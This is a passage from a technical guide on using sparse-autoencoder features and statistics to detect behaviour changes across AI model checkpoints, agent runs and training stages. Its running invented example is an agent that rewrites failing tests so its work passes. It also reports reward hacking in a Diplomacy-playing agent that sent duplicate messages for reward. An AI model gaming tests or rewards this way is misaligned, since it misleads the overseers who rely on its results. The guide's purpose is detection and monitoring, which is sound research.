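- Gemma 2 9B before and after fine-tuning to assume that the user is a woman
- two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one stable and one a preview

| Mean score | Language model only | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
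| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interestingness, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

The language-model method also usually had the higher acceptance rate, by a wide margin on Gemma. The 61.4% frequency is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 hypotheses. Kempf and colleagues judge the two methods about equal overall, apart from the consistent gap in abstraction.

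The individual hypotheses illustrate that gap. In the Gemini comparison, one method reported that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", and the other that it uses more pipe and hyphen characters. Both describe the same difference, which a direct count confirmed by finding tables in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. On Qwen, both methods found the harmful advice. The language-model version of the hypothesis had perfect accuracy but applied to only 17 test prompts (3.4%). The closest SAE version applied to 17.2% with 96.5% accuracy, probably because it also covered advice that was merely overconfident. Only the language-model method found that the fine-tuned Qwen wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

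Neither method discovered what Gemma had learned about its users. Kempf and colleagues checked why and found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out an assumption about gender. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models. The assumption appeared in less than 7% of the answers, with no significant difference between the models. The judge was also inconsistent, and classified two answers with the same phrase, "especially for women", in opposite ways. Before comparing two checkpoints, the team should therefore check whether its tasks give the agent a reason to misbehave. If the tasks are so easy that the agent always passes its tests honestly, its runs won't show what it does when tasks are hard.

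### Cost, detail and accuracy

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Jiang and colleagues found a clear advantage for SAE features when they compared one model with nine others. More of the SAE hypotheses passed the judge's check, and together they covered more of the target's distinctive answers. When they compared only two sets, the SAE hypotheses passed at a similar rate, and their coverage was similar or slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues compared only two sets at a time in all three of their comparisons, so their result is roughly what one would expect from the earlier study. However, the studies are not independent, because they share an author, Neel Nanda, and use the same reader model, SAE and judge model.

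The only evidence on how much computation each method needs comes from Jiang and colleagues, who counted the tokens each method processed to produce its hypotheses. None of Kempf and colleagues' five measures covers computation.

| Comparison | SAE features | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others, three times | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| Two models, LLaVA-Next and Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
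| Two system prompts against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The features cost about an eighth to a half as much, and they save the most when the team uses the same texts again.

Using features may not save anything on a single comparison of long runs. The windows overlap, so the reader has to process about 2 billion tokens for the invented corpus. A language model that compares pairs of runs processes about 400 million tokens if it is given only the agent's text, or 1 billion if it is also given the instructions and tool results. Counted in tokens, the features would break even after two to five comparisons. They could break even sooner with a reader that uses less compute per token, because the reader only has to process the text, while the language model also has to write out the differences it finds.

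Both studies found that SAE hypotheses are more specific. Jiang and colleagues count this as an advantage, but Kempf and colleagues mostly don't. Whether it is an advantage depends on the use. Someone describing a new model to its users will prefer a broad hypothesis such as "gives shorter answers". An engineer looking for the 18 runs in which an agent replaced an expected value needs the narrowest hypothesis possible, and can tolerate a list full of hypotheses about punctuation.

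Neither method is consistently more accurate, but they miss different things. In all three comparisons of an original model with a fine-tuned version (the third is LLaVA-Next, fine-tuned from Vicuna), only a language-model method reported that the fine-tuned model made more factual errors. This makes sense because a false sentence can contain the same concepts as a true one. An agent's false report of success may also be hard to distinguish from a true one by its features. The actions behind it, such as editing a test, should be easier to spot.

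### A behaviour in 2 old runs and 18 new ones

Suppose that 5,000 of the invented runs come from an old checkpoint and 5,000 from a new one, and that both checkpoints attempted the same tasks. The agent rewrote a failing test in 2 of the old runs and 18 of the new ones. Suppose also that the dictionary contains a feature that fires in exactly these 20 runs, which is a generous assumption.

Its run frequency is 0.04% in the old set and 0.36% in the new one, a difference of 0.32 percentage points. The threshold of 3 points that Jiang and colleagues use would remove it before anyone saw it, since a feature absent from the old set would have to fire in more than 150 new runs to pass. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. For a feature that fires in 10% of all runs, the difference between two random halves of the corpus has a standard deviation of

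$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{5000}} = 0.006,$$

or 0.6 points. More than half of such features will therefore differ by over 0.32 points through chance alone, and for features that fire in half of all runs it is about three quarters. If 10,000 features in the dictionary are this common, several thousand of them will rank above the one that matters.

The scoring that Kempf and colleagues propose makes this clearer by separating how often a behaviour applies from how reliably it points to one checkpoint. If the 20 runs belong to 20 different tasks, the behaviour applies to 0.4% of the pairs and points to the new checkpoint in 90% of those, and 0.4% × (2 × 0.9 − 1) equals the same 0.32 points. The difference is reliable but rare. A test on 500 held-out pairs, as in their study, would contain about two to which the behaviour applies.

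Dividing the frequencies instead of subtracting them gives a ratio of 9, which is much more striking. But features that fire in only a few runs often show high ratios by chance. If a feature is equally likely to fire under either checkpoint, these are its chances of showing a ratio of at least 9 in favour of the new one.

| Runs in which the feature fires | Split needed | Chance | Expected among 1,000 such features |
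|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 12.5% | 125 |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 or better | 1.1% | 11 |
| 20 | 18 to 2 or better | 0.02% | 0.2 |

A feature that fires in only one run has an infinite ratio half the time, because the count in the denominator is zero. If you sort by ratio, hundreds of these chance results will come before the test-rewriting feature, even though its split of 18 to 2 is far less likely to be due to chance.

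A *smoothed log-odds ratio* is a compromise between the two. The odds of a feature are the number of runs in which it fires divided by the number in which it doesn't. The score adds a constant $a$ to every count and takes the difference of the logarithms:

$$L_i = \ln\frac{k_{\text{new}} + a}{n_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{new}} + a} \;-\; \ln\frac{k_{\text{old}} + a}{n_{\text{old}} - k_{\text{old}} + a}.$$

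The constant has the same effect as adding $a$ runs in which the feature fired and $a$ in which it did not to each set. This hardly changes a score based on 2,500 runs, but it moves a score based on 3 runs much closer to zero. It also prevents division by zero. The table compares the scores for six invented features, each with 5,000 runs per set.

| Feature | Old runs | New runs | Difference | Ratio | $L$, $a = 0.5$ | $L$, $a = 5$ |
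|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, large change | 1,000 | 1,500 | 10 points | 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Common, slight change | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2 points | 1.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Test rewriting | 2 | 18 | 0.32 points | 9 | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| Rare | 1 | 9 | 0.16 points | 9 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Rarer | 0 | 5 | 0.10 points | infinite | 2.40 | 0.69 |
| Rarest | 0 | 3 | 0.06 points | infinite | 1.95 | 0.47 |

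A constant of 0.5 is a common default, but it is too small here because a split of 5 to 0 still ranks above 18 to 2. With $a = 5$, test rewriting ranks first. No feature that fires in fewer than 12 runs can score as high, and a feature that fires in 12 or more has a chance below 3 in 10,000 of doing so by accident. Even if all 65,536 features fired in the number of runs that makes such an accident most likely, fewer than 20 would match or outscore test rewriting by chance. A person can review that many in an afternoon. Real differences between the checkpoints will add more features to the list, most of them harmless.

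Another option is to divide $L$ by its standard error, which is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k_{\text{new}} + a} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}} - k_{\text{new}} + a} + \frac{1}{k_{\text{old}} + a} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}} - k_{\text{old}} + a}}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, this gives 11.5 for the large change in a common feature, 3.0 for test rewriting, 2.0 for the slight change and 1.6 for the split of 5 to 0. It handles chance differences well, but it favours common features because there is more evidence about them. Between two checkpoints that differ in style, hundreds of common features could score above 3. All the rankings come from the same four counts, so the team doesn't need to choose just one. It should sort by difference to see the broad changes and by $L$ with $a = 5$ to see the rare ones.

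Unlike ratios, log-odds also treat a feature's absence the same way as its presence. This matters because an agent that skips a step it almost always takes can be as worrying as one that does something new. Suppose a feature for running the full test suite fires in 4,998 of the old runs and 4,982 of the new ones. The ratio is 0.997, which is easy to overlook. But the feature is missing from 2 old runs and 18 new ones, and its log-odds score is −1.19, as far from zero as the score for test rewriting.

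This comparison assumes a feature that fires only when the agent rewrites a failing test. If the feature also fires in 50 runs of each set where the agent had a good reason to edit a test, the counts become 52 and 68. The difference is still 0.32 points, but the ratio drops to 1.3 and $L$ to 0.25, and about one in twelve equally common features would show a gap of that size by chance. Very small counts are just as much of a problem. If the new checkpoint had rewritten tests in 6 runs and the old one in none, about 16 of every 1,000 features that fire in six runs would show the same split by chance, and no choice of $a$ could separate the real difference from those.

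## Follow feature use across the stages of training

Comparing two checkpoints can show that an agent changed, but not when it changed or whether the change was gradual. If a team has runs from many points in training, it can pool each feature into one number per run and measure how closely that number follows the training step. The main evidence that this works on agent runs comes from Yan and colleagues, who trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy. Their search found habits they had not expected, but their tests of these findings are weaker than the headline figures suggest.

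### Correlation with the training step

*Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ, measures how consistently two quantities rise together. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of their values. The table shows one feature's summed value in five invented runs from different training steps.

| Training step | Feature value | Rank of step | Rank of value | Difference $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
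| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 6 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With $n$ runs and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

Many features are inactive in most runs, so those runs tie at zero. The team should give tied runs their average rank and compute an ordinary correlation between the two columns of ranks.

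The 90 in the table affects ρ no more than a 7 would, since either would rank fifth. *Isotonic regression* does take size into account. Of all the lines that never fall, it finds the one closest to the values, by averaging neighbours that are in the wrong order. Here the line is 1, 1, 5.5, 5.5, 90. One possible score for the feature is the share of the variance that this line explains. That share is over 99.9%, almost entirely because of the last run. Both methods do badly on a behaviour that appears and then disappears. For example, the values 0, 5, 9, 5, 0 have a ρ of zero.

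Five runs are too few for a search. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 give a ρ of 0.8 or more, so about 4,400 of 65,536 features would score that high by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns of the same problem when testing thousands of features against any target.

More runs solve that problem, but ρ still ranks rare features too low. Suppose the 10,000 invented runs come from 20 training steps, 500 from each, and all 20 runs with a rewritten test come from the last step. A feature that fires in exactly those 20 runs has a ρ of only about 0.07, because the other 9,980 runs are tied at zero whatever their step. If instead 2 of the 20 come from the first half of training and 18 from the second, ρ is about 0.03. Any common feature that drifts slightly will rank higher. For rare features, the smoothed log-odds ratio on early and late runs is a better choice.

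### Thousands of games of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, negotiate by message and compete for territory. The agent was Qwen3-235B, an open model. It could look up the board state, send messages, keep a diary, submit orders and end a phase. Each run is one game of about 50,000 tokens, while a *training run* is the whole process that produces thousands of games.

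The training method, GRPO, has the agent play 16 games under the same conditions. It then makes actions from games that scored above the group's average more likely, and actions from games that scored below it less likely. The agent earned 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it gained, and lost 1 point for each it lost. It also earned 0.02 points for each message during movement phases, and there were smaller bonuses and penalties.

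Yan and colleagues carried out two training runs, one in which the agent improved and one in which it did not. Each run had 25 steps, with 8 groups of 16 games per step, for a total of 6,400 games across both runs. The main analysis used 900 games from the successful run, taking 6 games from each of 6 groups at every step.

The researchers used Gemma 3 27B as the reader model, with an SAE of about 262,000 features. They correlated each feature's four pooled values (binary, maximum, mean and sum) with the training step, using both Spearman and isotonic correlation, which gave each feature eight scores. They took candidates from all eight scores, but Spearman correlation on the summed values produced the highest share of features that later passed validation.

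About 60% of features became more frequent or stronger over training. Summed feature values would also rise if the agent wrote more, so a team that sees most features increase should repeat the analysis with per-token values.

### From features to meta-features

Individual features were often accurate but not very informative. An analyst learns little from a feature for "our" and "your" alone, but together with features for "work together" and "I propose", it suggests that the agent is learning to propose alliances.

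Yan and colleagues therefore had a language model label each candidate feature and rate how useful it was for understanding the agent, from 1 to 5. They dropped features rated below 3 and had a language model group the rest by meaning into what they call *meta-features*, keeping rising and falling features separate. The model described each meta-feature in several sentences, with typical words and contexts, and turned the description into a hypothesis such as "increases with training: royal titles and grandiose rhetoric".

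For comparison, they generated hypotheses without SAE features. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game and then all the games from each training step, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 14 hypotheses from the summaries. These were mostly about broad changes, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany. The SAE hypotheses were more specific, as they had been in the comparisons of chat models.

### Emperors, duplicates and an unfinished phase

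The agent increasingly role-played as Napoleon or another monarch, and use of the features for "empire" and "royal titles" rose sharply at step 13. Keyword counts showed a similar pattern. The agent also more often switched languages in the middle of negotiations and interrupted its own reasoning to correct a mistake.

Another feature helped the researchers find duplicate messages. Fifty messages earned as much reward as a supply centre, whatever their content, so the agent learned to send the same message again and again. This is *reward hacking*, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. While checking these games by hand, the researchers noticed that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A text search for repeated entries confirmed both habits.

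In the abstract of the conference version, Yan and colleagues conclude that rewarded behaviours "generalize into structurally similar but unrewarded actions". That may be right, but the duplicate diary entries may have a simpler explanation. GRPO rewards whole games, so if an agent repeats both its messages and its diary entries in one game, the reward for the messages strengthens both habits. Training may also have made the agent more repetitive in general. Training again without the message reward would show whether the duplicate diary entries depend on it.

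In the third case, the researchers compared the failed training run with the good one. At each step, they trained a classifier on 20 selected features to tell which run a game came from. Its AUROC was at least 0.8 from step 6 and almost perfect after step 9, while the rewards of the two runs did not diverge until step 9. A single feature accounted for most of the difference. It fired when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase, which only the agent in the good run learned to do.

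Three steps of warning in a 25-step training run would be valuable, but the evidence may be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes circular analysis as choosing what to measure by looking at the same data used for the test. The paper reporting this warning does not say whether the researchers chose the 20 features on separate games. If they used 36 games per step from each training run, as in the main set, the best of 262,000 meaningless features would reach an AUROC of about 0.8 by luck. Luck doesn't explain the whole pattern, because it should have raised the scores before step 6 as well, and the leading feature makes sense.

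It is less clear whether anyone could have used the warning at the time. A classifier can separate two training runs without showing which one is going wrong. At step 6, the team would also have had to know which features to watch. Counting successful calls to the tool would probably have worked just as well, but someone would have had to think of it, and the feature was useful mainly because it showed what to count.

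### Tests with language models as judges

To test each hypothesis, Yan and colleagues gave an LLM judge two 250-token passages, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and asked which came later. The judge answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. Three models judged 50 pairs for each hypothesis, and a hypothesis passed if it significantly improved their accuracy.

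| Source of hypotheses | Passed | Share | Largest improvement listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-features | 26 of 29 | 90% | 53.0 points |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 45% | 35.0 points |
| LLM summaries | 3 of 14 | 21% | 26.7 points |

The way the researchers chose passages makes these results hard to interpret. For a behaviour that was supposed to increase, they took the late passage from text where the feature fired and the early passage at random. Suppose that the behaviour occurs in a share $q$ of random passages, and that the judge recognises it and follows the hypothesis. The judge is right whenever the early passage lacks the behaviour and guesses otherwise, so

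$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}.$$

A behaviour that stays at 5% of passages throughout training would still give an accuracy of 97.5%. Passing therefore shows that a judge can recognise the behaviour from its description. Only the correlation gives evidence that the behaviour became more common.

The researchers also tried choosing both passages at random. The average improvement was 7 points for features, compared with 8 when they selected passages by feature. With random passages, accuracy is

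$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q_{\text{late}} - q_{\text{early}}}{2},$$

so an improvement of 7 points over guessing means that the behaviour occurs in 14 percentage points more of the late passages. That is a real change for an average hypothesis. But the researchers do not report how many of the 29 meta-features would pass this stricter test, and the 90% applies only to the easier one.

Their table of results is also inconsistent. It counts nine single-feature hypotheses and three summary hypotheses as significant, but the three single-feature hypotheses it lists have p-values from 0.071 to 0.337, and the six summary hypotheses have p-values from 0.412 to 0.749. None of these is significant. An improvement of 26.7 points over 150 judgments (50 pairs and three judges) should have a p-value below 0.002, but the table gives 0.653. These rows are probably based on far fewer judgments than the caption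 states. The listed meta-features all have p-values below 0.0001, so they don't have this problem.

Grouping features seems to help. Keeping only the single features that the model rated as interesting raised their pass rate, but it stayed below that of the meta-features. Part of the remaining difference could come from the descriptions, because a judge can recognise a behaviour more easily from several sentences with examples than from a short label.

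### Why hypotheses that experts liked misled other people

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. They considered 90% of the summary hypotheses helpful, compared with 85% of the meta-features and 63% of the single features. They also rated the summary hypotheses clearest and the single features least clear.

The researchers then asked 32 paid volunteers to decide which of two passages came from later in training. The volunteers saw each pair without a hypothesis and then with one. There were 18 hypotheses, 12 from SAE features and 6 from summaries. These are some of the results:

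| Hypothesis | Source | Accuracy with hypothesis | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into "my" and "your" territory | SAE | 100% | +52 points |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% | +41 points |
| Adopts an imperial persona | SAE | 83% | +35 points |
| Proposes formal non-aggression pacts | SAE | 33% | −15 points |
| Negotiates in foreign languages | SAE | 20% | −28 points |
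| Struggles less with the tool for orders | Summaries | 0% | −48 points |

Seven of the 12 SAE hypotheses improved accuracy, but only one of the six summary hypotheses did. The effects of the SAE hypotheses ranged from a gain of 52 points to a loss of 28, and the worst summary hypothesis lowered accuracy by more than 28 points.

The experts saw three examples of each hypothesis and judged whether it was interesting enough to explore further. The volunteers instead had to apply it to a passage of 250 tokens. "Takes more risks" may be well worth exploring, but nobody can judge it from a few sentences of one game. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) had already warned against relying on people's opinions to evaluate explanations of AI systems.

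A useless hint should leave people guessing, with an accuracy of about 50%. Accuracy can fall below that if the hint gives them a reason to choose the wrong passage. For example, if both passages contain threats and the early one is harsher, the hint "aggression increases" can lead people to choose the early one by mistake. In the foreign-language test, which LLM judges had found easy, several pairs contained no foreign language. Volunteers who looked for it may have based their choice on something irrelevant, such as a foreign place name.

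Three of the 18 hypotheses described behaviour that *decreases* with training, and all three had an accuracy of 25% or less, a pattern the paper does not discuss. To use such a hypothesis as a hint, a volunteer has to choose the passage that doesn't show the behaviour. Many volunteers may have chosen the passage that did, although scoring the answers in the wrong direction would produce the same result. Either way, these results are weak evidence about whether the three hypotheses were true.

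The study also collected only 277 answers. If half of them came with a hypothesis, each of the 18 hypotheses received about eight. If everyone had guessed at random, about five hypotheses would have had an accuracy of at least 75% or at most 25%. In the study, 11 did. Some hypotheses therefore probably helped or misled people, but the results can't reliably show which ones. The changes in accuracy are also less informative than they look, because each is the accuracy minus 48%. The researchers describe a comparison on identical pairs, but they seem to have used one average baseline for all the hypotheses. A hypothesis tested on unusually difficult pairs would then look harmful even if it had no effect.

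### Putting the hypotheses into a prompt

If the learned behaviours help the agent win, describing them to an untrained agent should improve its play. Yan and colleagues added ten behaviours, with three examples of each, to the system prompt of the original Qwen3 model. It scored 43.65 on average, 14.2% higher than the 38.20 it scored without them.

They report ten games in each condition, with $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$. Taking the ± figures in the paper (8.06 and 2.24) as standard deviations, ten games per condition give

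$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{8.06^2/10 + 2.24^2/10}} \approx 2.06,$$

with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. Twenty games per condition give exactly the reported result. Either the researchers played 40 games, not 20, or they used the wrong number in the test. If it was the latter, the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Even a solid improvement would not show that the features had identified the right behaviours. The control prompt contained no extra advice, so any sensible guide to Diplomacy might have helped as much. A better control prompt would list ten plausible behaviours that did not become more common in training. The paper credits all ten behaviours to the SAE features, but two of them, hostility to Germany and taking calculated risks, closely match hypotheses that it elsewhere credits to the summaries.

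### What a trend in one training run can show

The 900 games came from only 25 versions of the agent, so an odd habit in one version could affect all 36 games from that step. Makin and Orban de Xivry call the mistake of treating such games as independent "inflating the units of analysis". With 900 independent games, a ρ of about 0.07 is significant at the 5% level, but with 25 independent values it must be about 0.4. It is therefore safer to average each feature over the games from a step and correlate the 25 averages with the step.

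Even those averages are not independent, because each version of the agent develops from the previous one. If a feature's use changes at random, it can end higher than it began and look like a trend. The only real test is to repeat the training and see whether the feature's use rises again, which is expensive. Training in the Diplomacy study cost about $30,000, yet all the findings come from two training runs in one game.

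The failed training run provides a partial control. If a feature rose in both runs, the cause is probably something they shared, such as the reward for messages. If it rose only in the successful run, it may be related to the improvement. Yan and colleagues also searched for features whose difference between the two runs grew over time. But comparing only one successful run with one failed run can't separate differences related to success from accidental ones.

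A correlation also can't show what would happen if someone changed the feature. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this by switching off single features in four models. The observed association correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 17–35% of cases. For example, when a model completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the feature with the strongest association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. In the Diplomacy study, the features belong to Gemma, so switching one off wouldn't affect how Qwen plays. To find out what caused a trend, the researchers would have to change the agent's training or its prompt.

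A trend can still help the team find when a behaviour began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the start and end of training can confuse when a shortcut becomes obvious with when it first appears. It recommends measuring how common the shortcut is at a few widely spaced checkpoints, finding the interval where it becomes more common, and examining that interval closely. This method worked in three cases, mostly with shortcuts that left clear traces in the wording or structure of the answers.

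Test rewriting also leaves clear traces, but in the invented corpus it is too rare for the available runs to show when it began. Even at the later rate of 0.36%, a step with 500 runs would contain no examples about 17% of the time. Finding none at step 12 and two at step 13 would therefore not show that the behaviour began at step 13. To date it, the team would have to generate several thousand new runs from each saved checkpoint.

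## Contrast successful runs with failed or flagged ones

Most agent runs have a pass or fail score, so a team can group them by outcome as well as by checkpoint or training step, and look for features that fire more often in one group than in the other. The calculation is simple, but it is hard to tell whether a feature is related to failure itself or to the tasks, models and run lengths that happen to go with failure.

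### A test for each feature

When the team records only whether a feature fired, four counts describe how the feature relates to the outcome. These are the counts for a feature that fires in all 20 invented runs where the agent rewrote a failing test, and in no others.

| | Fired | Did not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 20 | 6,980 | 7,000 |
| Failed | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the feature had nothing to do with the outcome. Here, that is the chance that 20 runs picked at random are all passes:

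$$p = \binom{7000}{20} \Big/ \binom{10000}{20} \approx 0.7^{20} \approx 0.0008.$$

This is the one-sided value. Including equally unlikely splits in the other direction raises it to about 0.001.

For pooled values such as the sum or the maximum, the usual choice is Welch's t-test. It divides the difference between the mean of the failed runs and the mean of the passed runs by the standard error of that difference:

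$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_F - \bar{x}_P}{\sqrt{s_F^2/n_F + s_P^2/n_P}}.$$

Unlike the older version of the t-test, it allows the two groups to have different variances, which is common here because a feature linked to failure usually varies more among failed runs. With thousands of runs, even a trivial difference can have a large $t$, so the team also needs an effect size. *Cohen's d* divides the same difference by the pooled standard deviation:

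$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_F - \bar{x}_P}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{(n_F-1)s_F^2 + (n_P-1)s_P^2}{n_F+n_P-2}.$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

Both measures can mislead when a feature is rare. If the team codes the feature above as 1 in the 20 runs that have it and 0 in the rest, Welch's test gives a $t$ of about 4.5 in absolute value and a p-value of about 0.0000075, less than a hundredth of the exact one. The test assumes that the group means are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption with 20 firings in one group and none in the other. Cohen's $d$ makes the association look weak. It is only 0.06 in absolute value, although every run with the feature passed, because 99.7% of the passing runs lack the feature, as do all the failing runs. For rare features, the team should use the exact test and look at the counts.

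### Choosing a correction

With 65,536 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 7.6 in 10 million, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%.

*Holm's correction* gives the same guarantee and never selects fewer features. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / $m$ (where $m$ is the number of tests), the second with 0.05 / ($m$ − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The gain is tiny with a big dictionary. After 146 significant features out of 24,576, the threshold has risen by only 0.6%.

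The *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction limits the expected share of false positives among the selected features. The team picks that share, $q$, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and keeps the first $k$ features.

The choice between Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg depends on what the team does next. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) chose Holm in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* because a person interpreted each significant feature by hand, and they wanted few false positives. Holm suits a published claim about a particular feature. In a search, a false lead wastes a few minutes of reading, while a missed one may be the behaviour the team most needed to find, so Benjamini–Hochberg with a $q$ of 0.1 or 0.2 is a better fit.

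None of the three corrections reliably finds the test-rewriting feature. Its p-value is about a thousand times too large for Bonferroni and still far too large for Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% would select it only if about 1,040 features had p-values at least as small, so it would be one of more than a thousand selected features. Testing fewer features helps only if the team cuts the number to 63 or fewer without looking at the outcomes, for example by keeping only features whose labels mention changing tests. To choose that filter, the team would already have to suspect that agents were changing tests, and would then have little need for the search.

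Ranking features against others of similar frequency is more useful. Among 1,000 features that each fire in 20 runs, fewer than one should fire only in passing runs by chance, so the test-rewriting feature would rank near the top even without reaching significance.

### Behaviour that the score counts as success

If the feature fired only in successful runs, it would have to fire in 40 of them to meet the Bonferroni threshold. If it fired only in failed runs, 12 would be enough, because there are fewer failed runs and such a split is therefore less likely by chance.

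The direction of the difference is a bigger problem than its size. A team that wants to know why its agent fails will read the features that are more common in failed runs. But test rewriting will be among the features associated with success, perhaps next to one for careful testing, because sorting runs by score puts any behaviour that works by influencing the score in the wrong group. The team should therefore read the features associated with success as well, and be suspicious of any that seem to guarantee a pass.

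A second score that the agent cannot influence would help more. If the team keeps a copy of the original tests and runs them on the final code, the 20 runs will pass the edited tests and fail the originals. The team can then compare runs where the two scores differ with runs where they match.

### An audit of GPT-2 that found the word "keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi carried out a complete contrast on a problem small enough to check by hand. They gave GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". This is a single-step task with no tools, so the results are weak evidence about agent runs. The study is still useful because the researchers tested their own explanation and found it was wrong.

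The model got 239 prompts right and 61 wrong. For each prompt, the researchers averaged the values of 24,576 SAE features over the last three tokens, then compared the two groups using Welch's test with Holm's correction. They found 146 significant features, and 105 had an absolute $d$ above 0.8. The strongest, feature 17,491, had a $d$ of 2.93 and a label about cryptographic keys. Its mean value was 10.28 on the failed prompts and 0.18 on the others.

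The feature fired on 45 prompts, the ones in which the object changing hands was "the keys". GPT-2 failed 42 of these (93.3%), but only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). Because a program chose the objects at random, the comparison is close to an experiment on the word, and it is good evidence that "keys" makes GPT-2 fail. One possible explanation is that the word activates the concept of encryption, which interferes with the model's ability to keep track of the names. The comparison doesn't show that the word causes failures through feature 17,491, so the researchers used three controls to test this.

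- **Ablation.** They removed the feature's contribution from the activation at every token and ran the 45 prompts again. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. It fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is one fewer correct answer.
- **Raw activations.** A classifier trained on the 768 numbers of the raw activation predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929. The 100 strongest features reached 0.927, and all the features together 0.933.
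- **Five random seeds.** They generated five sets of 300 prompts. GPT-2 failed between 75.0% and 93.3% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but feature 17,491 came first only in the original one.

The ablation rules out the simplest explanation but not others. Nine more features had a $d$ of at least 2.66, and many of them probably responded to the same word, so removing one may have left the information in place. This likely overlap also makes the third result less alarming. The features that came first in the other four sets had ranked second, third or fifth in the original, so the order within a group of near-duplicates seems random. The original set was also the most extreme of the five, with the highest failure rate on "keys" prompts and the lowest accuracy overall.

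On its own, feature 17,491 had an AUROC of 0.839. A rule that predicts failure whenever the prompt contains "keys" would score 0.84 on the same counts, so the feature predicted failure no better than a text search. It was useful because it pointed to the word, which nobody had suspected.

When the researchers left out the 45 prompts, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5. Part of the drop is due to lower statistical power, since only 19 failures remained. Even so, most of the 146 features seem to have reflected one fact about one word. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent this, because the association is real. Before interpreting a long list of significant features, a team should check how many of them fire in the same runs.

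### Robot runs with many steps

Two robot studies compare the features of successful and failed multi-step runs. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements. Like an agent, it acts, observes the result and continues until it succeeds or runs out of time.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded 500 simulated runs of OpenVLA, an open model, on ten household tasks, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. They trained a dictionary of 2,048 features and used each feature's average over the last 40 steps to predict the outcome. On 95 held-out runs, predictions from the features had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for predictions from the raw activations.

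These scores are less impressive given how much the tasks differed, with success rates ranging from 12% to 80%. The ten rates imply that a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70. The features scored 0.68 during the first 80 steps and 0.71 before the estimated point after which the robot could no longer recover. The comparison is rough because the sets of runs differ slightly, but much of the early warning may come from recognising hard tasks.

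The same problem affects single features. For each one, Rogers and colleagues took the 30 runs in which it was strongest and counted the successes. Four features had only one success each. For three of these, all 30 runs came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which the robot completed in 6 of 50 attempts. Thirty runs drawn at random from those 50 would include at most one success about 3% of the time. Among 2,048 features, a few that merely detect moka pots could produce this result by chance.

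Feature 480 is more convincing because 29 of its 30 runs failed and the runs came from four tasks. But its meaning depended on the task. In the moka pot tasks, it fired when the arm stalled near a pot. In another task, it fired when the gripper held or touched a mug near an open microwave, which is normal progress. All the test runs came from the same ten tasks, so the study doesn't show whether any feature would keep its meaning on a new task.

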